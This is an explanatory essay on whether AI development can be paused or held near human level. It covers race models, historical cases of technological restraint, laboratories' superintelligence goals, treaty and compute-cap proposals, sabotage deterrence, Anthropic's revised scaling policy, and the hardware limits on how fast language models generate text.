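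Rivals are rarely equal, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) compares a leading country with one that is behind. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers, and that pausing carries none. If both countries consider a catastrophe costly enough, both pause. If they worry more about losing, both race, which is most likely when they are almost level. Between these extremes, the countries may be in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause if the other does. Alternatively, the leader may pause because it fears a catastrophe while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. Trust would not help in that case, since the follower would race even if it were certain that the leader had stopped. The paper concludes that a pause can be in each country's own interest, but that the room for one currently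 appears limited. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### What verification changes

Verification means checking that a rival has stopped. In an assurance game, it only has to make each side confident enough that the other has stopped. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game and that checks that are far from perfect could therefore be enough. They might mainly establish some initial trust, which would grow as each country saw the other keep the agreement.

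In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who knows that its rival has stopped still has a reason to continue, because it can then win. Inspections help only if they reveal cheating early enough for the other side to restart and take away the cheater's advantage. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that an agreement between two countries can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement.

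In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but gets about 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it would need 12 months, rather than six, to catch up if the leader paused. But both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, which would make a secret restart faster. After a two-year pause, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. Monitoring becomes too expensive once that time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens in month 19 of the pause. At half the cost, monitoring would support an agreement to pause until month 32, and at double the cost it would never support one.

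These results come from an invented scenario, and Gan leaves out the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors into your data centres. But an agreement to stop at human level would become harder to keep each year unless it also limited the supply of chips, a difficulty that appears in the example but not in the two-player tables.

### Technologies that people have held back

Grace doubts that technology is inevitable. She published her essay three months before an open letter asked AI developers for a six-month pause. At the time, many people who worried about AI dismissed the idea of slowing it down. She lists technologies she considers valuable that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, gene drives, geoengineering and many kinds of medical research. The American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although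 strep A kills about 500,000 people a year.

She also thinks economic forces are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. This is good evidence that people can overlook something very valuable, but weaker evidence about what they do after they notice it.

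Restraint does not always require a treaty. Grace points out that people all over the world avoid eating sand because almost nobody would benefit from eating it. If building a superintelligence would probably kill the builder, knowing that might be enough to deter everyone.

The 1975 Asilomar conference is a favourite example of scientists holding back. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, after a pause of about seven months, some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, with the most dangerous experiments still forbidden. By 1978 researchers working with the company Genentech had bacteria producing human insulin, and the rules became looser over the following years. The delay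 therefore succeeded, but it did not stop the field from developing.

Human reproductive cloning is a better example of stopping. Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, and dozens of countries have since outlawed the cloning of people. In 2018 scientists in China announced the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly, so the technical obstacles may not be very large, yet nobody has shown that a human clone exists. The ban on editing the genes of babies has held less well, since the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins that same year, and a court sent him to prison. Grace finds it significant that countries have avoided such work without any explicit agreement, even though genetic changes might make their people more competitive.

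The obvious reply is that the reward was small or distant. A clone starts as a baby, so a government that cloned its best physicist would wait at least twenty years to learn whether it had gained anything. A better AI system can earn money within weeks. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, published in September 2026 after the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown, argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but that commercial rivals rarely do. It cites the Boeing 737 Max. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing concealed the aircraft's limitations, and two crashes killed 346 people. This resembles the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which competitors give up safety for speed. But regulators then grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States, so active prevention succeeded despite a very large commercial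 interest, though only after the deaths.

The article also mentions American attempts to limit encryption in the 1990s, a clearer case of failed restraint. Businesses wanted strong encryption, foreign programmers could write it, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of its export controls.

Military cases are closer to what Vinge had in mind. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The country already had atomic bombs, and the question was whether to go on to a weapon with almost no limit on its power. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested asking other nations to promise not to build it either, and thought that instruments already in use would probably detect a test. Nobody tried this, and President Truman ordered the work to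 continue in January 1950. The United States tested a full-scale device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. Soviet physicists had started before Truman decided, so American restraint alone would probably not have stopped them.

The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet government secretly expanded its own programme. Anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but Russia did not admit the cause until 1992. The Soviet Union was Vinge's "someone else" in this case, but the Americans did not restart their programme in response. They had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. A country that expected superintelligence to decide every future conflict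 would find it much harder to let a rival develop it alone.

### What each side has to assume

Vinge's conclusion follows if the benefit of the next step outweighs the danger for whoever takes it, and if nobody can detect and stop them in time. The hydrogen bomb came close to meeting these conditions, but human cloning didn't because it offered too little benefit. Grace's argument depends on developers believing that the danger is large and that it threatens them too. She guesses that convincing the ten most important heads of AI laboratories would slow progress considerably, but admits she has little evidence for this.

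They also need different assumptions about what happens to the safety work of a developer who falls behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it is wasted, because only the winner's precautions count. Grace tried a model in which half of each side's safety work also protects the other. In her example, the rival spends nothing on safety, and an unsafe AI has a 7% chance of destroying everyone. A developer who puts all its effort into safety is certain to lose the race, but she found that this was still the best choice because it makes the rival's victory so much safer.

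Grace's case is weakest when developers disagree about the danger. Suppose that, in her two-player game, A puts the chance of disaster at 50% and B puts it at 10%. B expects to gain by continuing, whether or not A stops. A knows this and expects to lose six units if it also continues and ten if it stops alone, so it continues. One developer that thinks the risk is low is enough to keep a more worried one in the race, unless someone can change the first developer's mind or force it to stop.

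## What developers said they were building, and the first calls to stop, 2023–early 2026

The first large public attempt to change developers' minds came in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the language model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose it if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules that would ensure any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue,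 as could the use of products already on the market.

According to The Decoder, the signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers from DeepMind. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

No laboratory announced a pause. In April Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but was doing other work on top of GPT-4. In May Google said it was already training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. When it released Gemini in December, it claimed the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the tests it reported. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July, but these were weaker than GPT-4, so the pause proposed in the letter would not have covered them. Musk also announced a new AI company, xAI, in July, which he had registered two weeks before the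 letter's date.

OpenAI may therefore have done roughly what the letter asked for some of the six months, for its own reasons, while Google did not. Outsiders could not check either company, because the letter gave no measure of "more powerful", OpenAI had not published how much computing it used to train GPT-4, and the signatories did not say how anyone would verify a pause. A laboratory that stopped would have had to trust its rivals to do the same. A public request was not enough to stop the companies, but they might have acted differently under an agreement they could check.

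### OpenAI's reasons for going on

Two months after the letter, OpenAI's leaders explained why they did not think stopping was the answer. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI might exceed experts in most fields within ten years and might threaten humanity's existence. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they gave four reasons for thinking it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence.

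They began with the size of the benefits. This is a good reason to expect people to resist a ban, since each year of delay would harm people whom a superintelligence might have cured. But the benefits arrive only if the machine is safe, and a pause would only delay them. The size of the benefits would also justify a long wait if waiting made a disaster less likely.

Their next reason was that the cost of building a superintelligence falls each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a draft treaty, accepts this. It cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year, so that after five years a developer would need 1/243 as much. A ban that was easy to police at first would therefore become hard to police, unless it also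 slowed the research that makes training cheaper. In the short run, though, the most advanced models were becoming more expensive. Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and few organisations could spend that much.

OpenAI's leaders also pointed to the rapidly growing number of developers. More developers make an agreement harder to reach and, in most versions of the race model described earlier, make the race more dangerous. But nearly all developers depend on the same few suppliers, so a government that controlled the supply of chips would not have to persuade every developer. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, notes that ASML alone makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and that TSMC manufactures the great majority of the chips.

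Finally, they called superintelligence "inherently part of the technological path we are on". Taken literally, this assumes that people can't leave the path, which is the point in question. A better version of the argument is that the work that makes a chatbot more useful also brings superintelligence closer, so there is no separate project to cancel. That makes it hard to draw a line, though regulators in other fields often set limits on a continuous range, as with speed limits and uranium enrichment.

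They concluded that stopping would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. These reasons better explain why stopping would be difficult than why it would be risky. The risk is presumably the one Vinge described, that careful developers would stop and careless ones would finish the work.

Yet in the same document, OpenAI proposed some of the measures that a stop would need. It suggested that an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, should inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and thought that tracking computing and energy use "could go a long way". It also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability could grow each year, and it returned to the idea of limits in 2026. OpenAI's leaders therefore thought that the world could inspect and slow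 AI development, but doubted that the world could stop it.

### Aims beyond human level

Most leading laboratories first aimed to build human-level AI. Aguirre lists OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI as founded specifically to develop it. From 2024, several companies named superintelligence as their goal instead.

After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its founding announcement promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company planned to sell nothing before then, so that commercial pressure would not distract it. It intended to increase its systems' abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Under this plan, the company has no reason to stop at human level, because it would have nothing to sell at that point.

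In January 2025 Altman wrote in his blog post *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he described OpenAI as "before anything else" a superintelligence research company.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of the same month. In a public letter in July he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal one. An assistant of human-level ability could do most of what he described, such as helping people reach their goals and be better friends, so it is unclear whether Meta was aiming at superintelligence in the usual sense.

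Microsoft followed in November, when Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a superintelligence team. He called its goal humanist superintelligence, meaning very advanced systems that work within limits and stay under human control. He rejected the idea of a race. One of his main examples was a medical diagnosis system that could surpass every doctor without being able to do much else. Microsoft had previously kept to a contract with OpenAI that barred it from pursuing AGI on its own, and it announced the new team nine days after the two companies published revised terms. That restriction was easier to accept than a pause would have been, because Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in the meantime.

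Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred the phrase "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Few declared aims include a speed-up factor, and his is at least 10,000 times smaller than Harris's.

Statements like these are good evidence of the companies' intentions, but they are not reliable forecasts, because they also help to attract investors and staff. None of these companies described human-level AI as a stopping point, and OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence said they meant to go past it.

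### Limits on computing and speed

Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded and runs the Future of Life Institute. He grants that human-level AI might be manageable, since the world already more or less manages its many clever people. But he thinks "we won't get to stay at roughly human level", because developers will compete to sell better systems, users will be afraid of falling behind one another, and the systems will be able to improve themselves. He adds that people could prevent this if a few developers held the technology and felt no pressure to race.

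His plan has separate mechanisms for superintelligence and for human-level AI. To prevent superintelligence, governments would cap the total computing that goes into any AI system's output at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, more than anyone had used to train a model by March 2025. They would also limit a running system to 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second.

The second cap is a rare attempt to limit the speed of machine thought by law, but it allows the output of about 100,000 H100s. By Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, that would be enough to run 100,000 minds at human speed, or one mind 100,000 times as fast if signal delays did not slow it down. A cap on operations per second mainly limits throughput, so a government that wanted to limit serial speed would have to restrict it directly. Aguirre mentions that chips could enforce such a limit.

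Much of the enforcement would be built into the chips. Each would hold a secret cryptographic key and would work only with software and partner chips on an approved list. A regulator could license a set amount of computing at a time, and a system would stop when its licence ran out. Aguirre argues that the newest chips already have the hardware for a first version of this. Scher and colleagues are less confident, and think owners could probably defeat remote controls if inspectors didn't know where the chips were, for example by never installing the update that switches the controls on.

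Aguirre admits that caps of this size would probably not prevent human-level AI, so he relies on legal liability to do that. Developers would be liable for any harm caused by a system that combined great ability, broad scope and the freedom to act on its own, even without proof of negligence, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Developers could avoid the strictest rules by leaving out one of the three properties or by proving that they could control the system. They would also need licences, with stricter conditions for more capable systems. Liability might deter a company that expects to survive its mistakes and pay for them, but it would do less to deter one that expects either enormous profits or a disaster that would leave no courts to hold it liable.

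### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names signatories who agree on little else, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 134,000 people have signed.

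This comes closest to a proposal to stop at human level, because it would allow everything short of superintelligence. But it is unclear where superintelligence begins. The press release defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, quotes a passage published with the Statement that says "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Because AI abilities are uneven, a system could meet the first definition years before it met the second.

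The Statement also leaves open who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, and how anyone would enforce the prohibition. Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That describes the conditions fairly, but if no one ever met them, the prohibition would be permanent.

A poll by the institute found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used the 5% figure to claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The other 95% may include people who were unsure or wanted something else, so the 64% is the better measure, though it comes from an organisation that campaigns on the issue.

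### A treaty that stops below human level

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, would stop development before AI could automate AI research, because they think superintelligence might follow within months or a few years. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

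The treaty forbids new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ban would cover a run as large as the one that trained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. People could keep using existing models.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Such a low limit might be enough because 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed, would need about two weeks to reach the lower training limit but about four years to reach the upper one. A secret project would therefore need many more chips, and the more it had, the easier it would be to find.

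Aguirre's cap on total computing, 10<sup>27</sup> operations, is a thousand times higher than the treaty's upper limit. If training continued to become three times more efficient each year, in a little over six years a run at the treaty's limit would produce a model as good as one trained at Aguirre's cap today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods. They call this "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because ordinary home computers could otherwise eventually become dangerous.

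Governments would verify the treaty by tracing chips from the factory, monitoring power consumption, rewarding whistleblowers and giving inspectors physical access to data centres. They would also interview AI researchers, only thousands or tens of thousands of whom have the necessary skills. If a country defied the treaty, the others could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt its projects. The restrictions might end once scientists had spent years working out how to control AI and agreed their methods would work on a superintelligence.

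| Proposal | What it would stop | How it would be enforced | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Superintelligence, and human-level AI that nobody can show to be controllable | Computing caps, locks on chips, liability and licences | When people choose to go further, with a scientific understanding of the risks |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Not specified | After scientific consensus and strong public support |
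| Scher and colleagues | New general AI well below human level | Training limits, inspections, research restrictions and sanctions | After years of success in controlling AI, possibly decades |

The draft treaty supports OpenAI's view that stopping would take something like global surveillance, although it would mostly monitor chips and a small profession. Its drafters admit that governments could misuse these powers, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will does not yet exist. The treaty would also leave existing chips in use, so a country that broke it openly could restart quickly. The proposal explains fairly clearly how a stop could work, but gives no evidence that governments would accept one.

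### Stopping a rival by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a way to restrain a race without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI. (Three months later Wang joined Meta to lead its superintelligence laboratory.)

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one country tried to build a superintelligence before everyone else, its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project. If the country lost control of the machine, the rivals would be in danger, and if it kept control, they would be at its mercy. The rivals could begin with covert attacks that spoil a training run and, if necessary, go on to physical attacks on data centres. A country that expected this would see little point in trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the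 result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. To keep it stable, they suggest that countries announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of those centres to avoid mistakes.

In Grace's first game, which has no risk of disaster, a player who builds alone spends one unit and gains ten. If sabotage can only take away the gain, it has to succeed more than 90% of the time to make building unprofitable. If a successful attack also does four units of damage, about 64% is enough. The payoffs are invented, but weak sabotage would not deter a country that expected a very large prize.

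RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government, published a critical response the same month, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr later restated the objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. That number may be too high, since an attacker might need to disrupt only the site of the largest training run, but the attacker would have to know which site that was. Mazarr doubts that spies could learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war.

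He also sees no obvious point at which to attack. If superintelligence arrives through many small steps, each government would have to decide which step justified an attack, and a nervous one might strike a project that posed no threat. A country that finished first could also use its superintelligence to prevent the attack. Mazarr adds that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, while MAIM depends on being able to strike first.

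Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make the threats predictable. Much of the disagreement is about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. If one last step brought an overwhelming advantage, governments would have a strong motive to attack just before a rival took it. They would have less reason to panic if the advantage grew slowly and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, because no single step would be decisive.

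Mazarr wants the United States and China to watch each other closely, protect their own data centres and infrastructure, and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to keep investing so that it does not fall far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, similarly aims to make the AI industry more resilient without disrupting American progress. These plans might make a war less likely, but they would not hold AI at human level, and well-protected data centres would be harder to shut down by force.

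### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised to stop under certain conditions. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, three days before the six-month pause proposed in the open letter would have ended. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. The policy would therefore have allowed Anthropic to pass human level if its safeguards kept up.

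On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped this commitment in the third version of the policy. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it did so because of "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains industry-wide recommendations, regular risk reports with outside review, and an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead, which is close to what the race model predicts for a developer that can see its rivals.

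OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company makes such an exception, the least careful one can lead all the others to lower their standards.

Anthropic's decision is the strongest evidence from these years in support of Vinge. A company that had made caution part of its identity gave up a promise to stop, and named competition as a reason. But Anthropic dropped the pledge without ever having announced a pause under it. In May 2025, when it could not rule out that a new model had reached a dangerous level, it added the required safeguards and released the model on schedule. The promise had also bound Anthropic alone, which is the hardest kind to keep in an assurance game. By early 2026 no government had offered the leading developers an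 agreement that would stop their rivals too, so nobody knew whether they would accept one.

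## How fast AI models run now, and what that speed buys

While the companies argued about whether to slow AI development, they were making their models run faster. In a 2024 essay, Amodei expected powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He noted in a footnote that chatbots already worked at about this speed, since they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. He added that bigger models had slowed writing about as much as better chips had sped it up. Since then, companies have begun to sell speed as a separate product, and the fastest models write hundreds or thousands of tokens a second, though it is harder to tell how much sooner they finish a job.

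### Why a model writes one token at a time

A language model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. To choose a token, the model turns the text so far into lists of numbers. Each layer in turn combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes the results to the next. The last layer gives a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer. The model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, because they are available from the start, but it cannot begin computing the tenth token of its answer until the software has picked the ninth.

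Each pass through the layers uses all of the model's active weights. (In many large models, only a fraction of the weights are active for any one token.) A graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip, has too little space on the processor to hold a large model, so it keeps the weights in separate memory and fetches them again for every token. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed of a single answer:

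tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, uses all 31 billion of its weights for each token. At one byte per weight, that means reading 31 gigabytes per token. 3DTested lists the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin GPU as 22 terabytes a second, so one Rubin could generate at most about 710 tokens a second. The real limit is lower, because the model also has to read stored data about the earlier text, which grows with the length of the conversation.

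A company can fetch the weights once and use them to write a token for each of many customers, but this raises only throughput.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

Engineers can raise the bandwidth limit by putting memory on the processor, as in Nvidia's Groq 3 chips, which came out of a $20 billion deal with the start-up Groq. Nvidia lists 500 megabytes of memory on each chip, with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second. That is nearly seven times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, but Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that a Rubin has 576 times as much memory. Gemma's weights alone would fill about 62 Groq chips, and a very large model would need more than a thousand. Nvidia sells the chips in racks of 256, called Groq 3 LPX, with a combined bandwidth of 40,000 terabytes a second.

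Cerebras, an American chip company, instead makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on it. Er (2026) explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* that the weights stay in place while the tokens flow through the layers from one wafer to the next.

Taalas, a Toronto start-up, builds a model's weights into the transistors, so the chip never has to fetch them. This resembles the machine that the engineer in the first section imagined, with a circuit for every connection. Taalas's first chip contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the company claims about 17,000 tokens a second, 74 times the speed of an Nvidia H200, but nobody had published an independent test when AI Central wrote about it. The engineer had hoped for a speed-up of about a million. A Taalas chip can also run only one model, apart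 from small adjustments, and Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) notes that leading models go out of date every few months. Even so, the chip maker AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026.

### Getting several tokens from one pass

The bandwidth formula assumes that each pass produces one token, but speculative decoding can produce several. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, because it can process known tokens in parallel. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token. When done properly, speculative decoding doesn't change the quality of the large model's writing.

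Suppose that the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a. With a draft of k tokens, the average number gained per pass is

1 + a + a² + ... + a<sup>k</sup>

If a is 0.8, a four-token draft yields about 3.4 tokens per pass, an eight-token draft yields about 4.3, and no draft, however long, can yield more than 5. Drafting therefore makes the model a few times faster at most, unless the text is very predictable, and the time the small model spends writing the draft reduces the gain.

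Xiaomi used a related method to run a trillion-weight model on eight ordinary GPUs. According to the German article *1000 Tokens/s*, the model reached 1,000 tokens a second by predicting several tokens in each pass and storing many of its weights in four bits each to reduce the data fetched.

Diffusion models go further and give up the left-to-right order. They start with a block of blank or random tokens and revise all of them together over several rounds. A model that finishes 256 tokens in 32 rounds runs through its layers 32 times instead of 256. But the rounds still have to run one after another. When later steps of an argument depend on earlier ones, the model may need more rounds to get them right, which would reduce the speedup.

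### Speeds in 2026

Most models still write at roughly the speed Amodei described. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests public services every six hours while they handle several requests at once (*Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*). Its *Grok 4.6 vs Gemma 4 31B* lists 58 tokens a second for xAI's Grok 4.6 and 35 for Gemma 4 31B.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most intelligent model, could run on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times its Standard speed, which implies that Standard runs at about 54 tokens a second. At first, only selected customers could use Ultrafast mode.

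In late September OpenAI introduced an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model. Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (2026) reports a speed of up to 300 tokens a second. That is up to eight times the usual speed in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and up to six times the usual speed through its API, the service that other companies' software uses. Even in this mode, Astra is less than half as fast as the less capable model, so Amodei's trade-off between size and speed still applies.

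Among these systems, Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack has the highest independently measured speed. Artificial Analysis ran Gemma on it with 100,000 tokens of input and found a median of 3,431 tokens a second. According to Tom's Hardware, Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests one after another to a private service with no other users. The fastest public service for the same model reached 870 tokens a second, but it shared its hardware among customers, so the comparison favours Nvidia. Nvidia also showed the rack generating 10,996 tokens a second on stage, a figure its own presenter called "self-reported".

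Cerebras (2026) claims more than 4,400 tokens a second per user for its new CS-4 system on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. GPU racks are also getting faster. In November, EconoTimes reported that an Nvidia GB300 rack ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 848 tokens a second for one agent, up from 596 about a month earlier (*Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*). Since the rack was the same, the 42% gain probably came from better software.

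### What holds back Nvidia's rack

Memory bandwidth does not explain the LPX rack's speed. At 40 petabytes a second, the rack could read 31 gigabytes of weights about 1.3 million times a second, about 375 times the measured token rate. Each token took 291 microseconds at the measured speed, and reading the weights takes less than one microsecond. Nvidia also reports that the rack generated 3,382 tokens a second with 10,000 tokens of input, slightly fewer than with 100,000. If reading from memory limited the speed, the longer input should have slowed the rack down.

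Most of the time probably goes on steps that have to wait for each other. The rack splits each layer's work among many chips, which then have to combine their results before the next step can begin. A model of Gemma's size has about 60 layers, and each usually needs two such exchanges, one after the part that looks back over earlier text and one after the part that processes the result. Tom's Hardware gives the delay between chips as 350 nanoseconds. With a single crossing per exchange, the delay for one token is

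60 × 2 × 350 nanoseconds = 42 microseconds

which limits the rack to about 24,000 passes a second. That is already more than 50 times lower than the bandwidth limit, but still seven times the measured speed.

Each chip has 96 links, too few to connect it directly to the other 255, so some exchanges have to pass through other chips and take more than one crossing. If an exchange needs four crossings on average, which is only a guess, the delay comes to 168 microseconds, more than half of the time per token. The rest would be arithmetic inside the chips. The Taalas chip gives some idea of how long that arithmetic takes, because it fetches no weights and sends nothing to other chips. It takes about 1.8 microseconds for each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, by Taalas's figures, compared with 4.9 per layer for Gemma on Nvidia's rack.

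These estimates assume one token per pass, but Nvidia's rack may produce more. In Nvidia's own test on programming questions, the median speed was 4,767 tokens a second, and a fifth of the answers exceeded 5,520. Nvidia's software schedules the work down to the clock cycle, so each pass should take about the same time whatever the text. The variation in speed therefore suggests that the rack was drafting tokens and accepting more of them in some answers than in others. If so, each pass takes longer than 291 microseconds, and the crossings leave more of that time unexplained.

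Adding chips would not remove these delays, though better engineering might shorten them. Nvidia explains that on many systems, one chip sends a request to transfer data, another confirms it, and the two may then have to wait for a free link. This fixed delay is small compared with the time spent moving data when a machine serves many users at once, but it can outweigh the benefit of splitting up the work when the machine serves one user as fast as possible. Nvidia's software plans every transfer in advance, so chips can send each small piece of a result as soon as it is ready. Light travels about 100 metres in 350 nanoseconds, far more than the height of a rack, so the present delay comes mostly from circuits rather than distance.

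If Gemma wrote a million tokens a second, one per pass, each of its 60 layers would have to finish in about 17 nanoseconds. That is about 33 cycles on a chip running at two billion cycles a second, including any time spent exchanging results.

### Comparing models with people

People speak at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240, and fast typists manage about 60. The table below compares these rates with the models' writing speeds, counting each token as three quarters of a word. The first row uses Nvidia's estimate for popular AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps.

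| System | Tokens a second | Times speaking speed | Times reading speed | Times typing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular agents | 60 | 18 | 11 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | 300 | 90 | 56 | 225 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | 750 | 225 | 140 | 560 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 1,000 | 640 | 2,600 |

If human speed means the speed of speech, ordinary models fall within Amodei's range and the fastest are well above it. Harris's millionfold speedup would require 3.3 million tokens a second, about a thousand times the LPX measurement.

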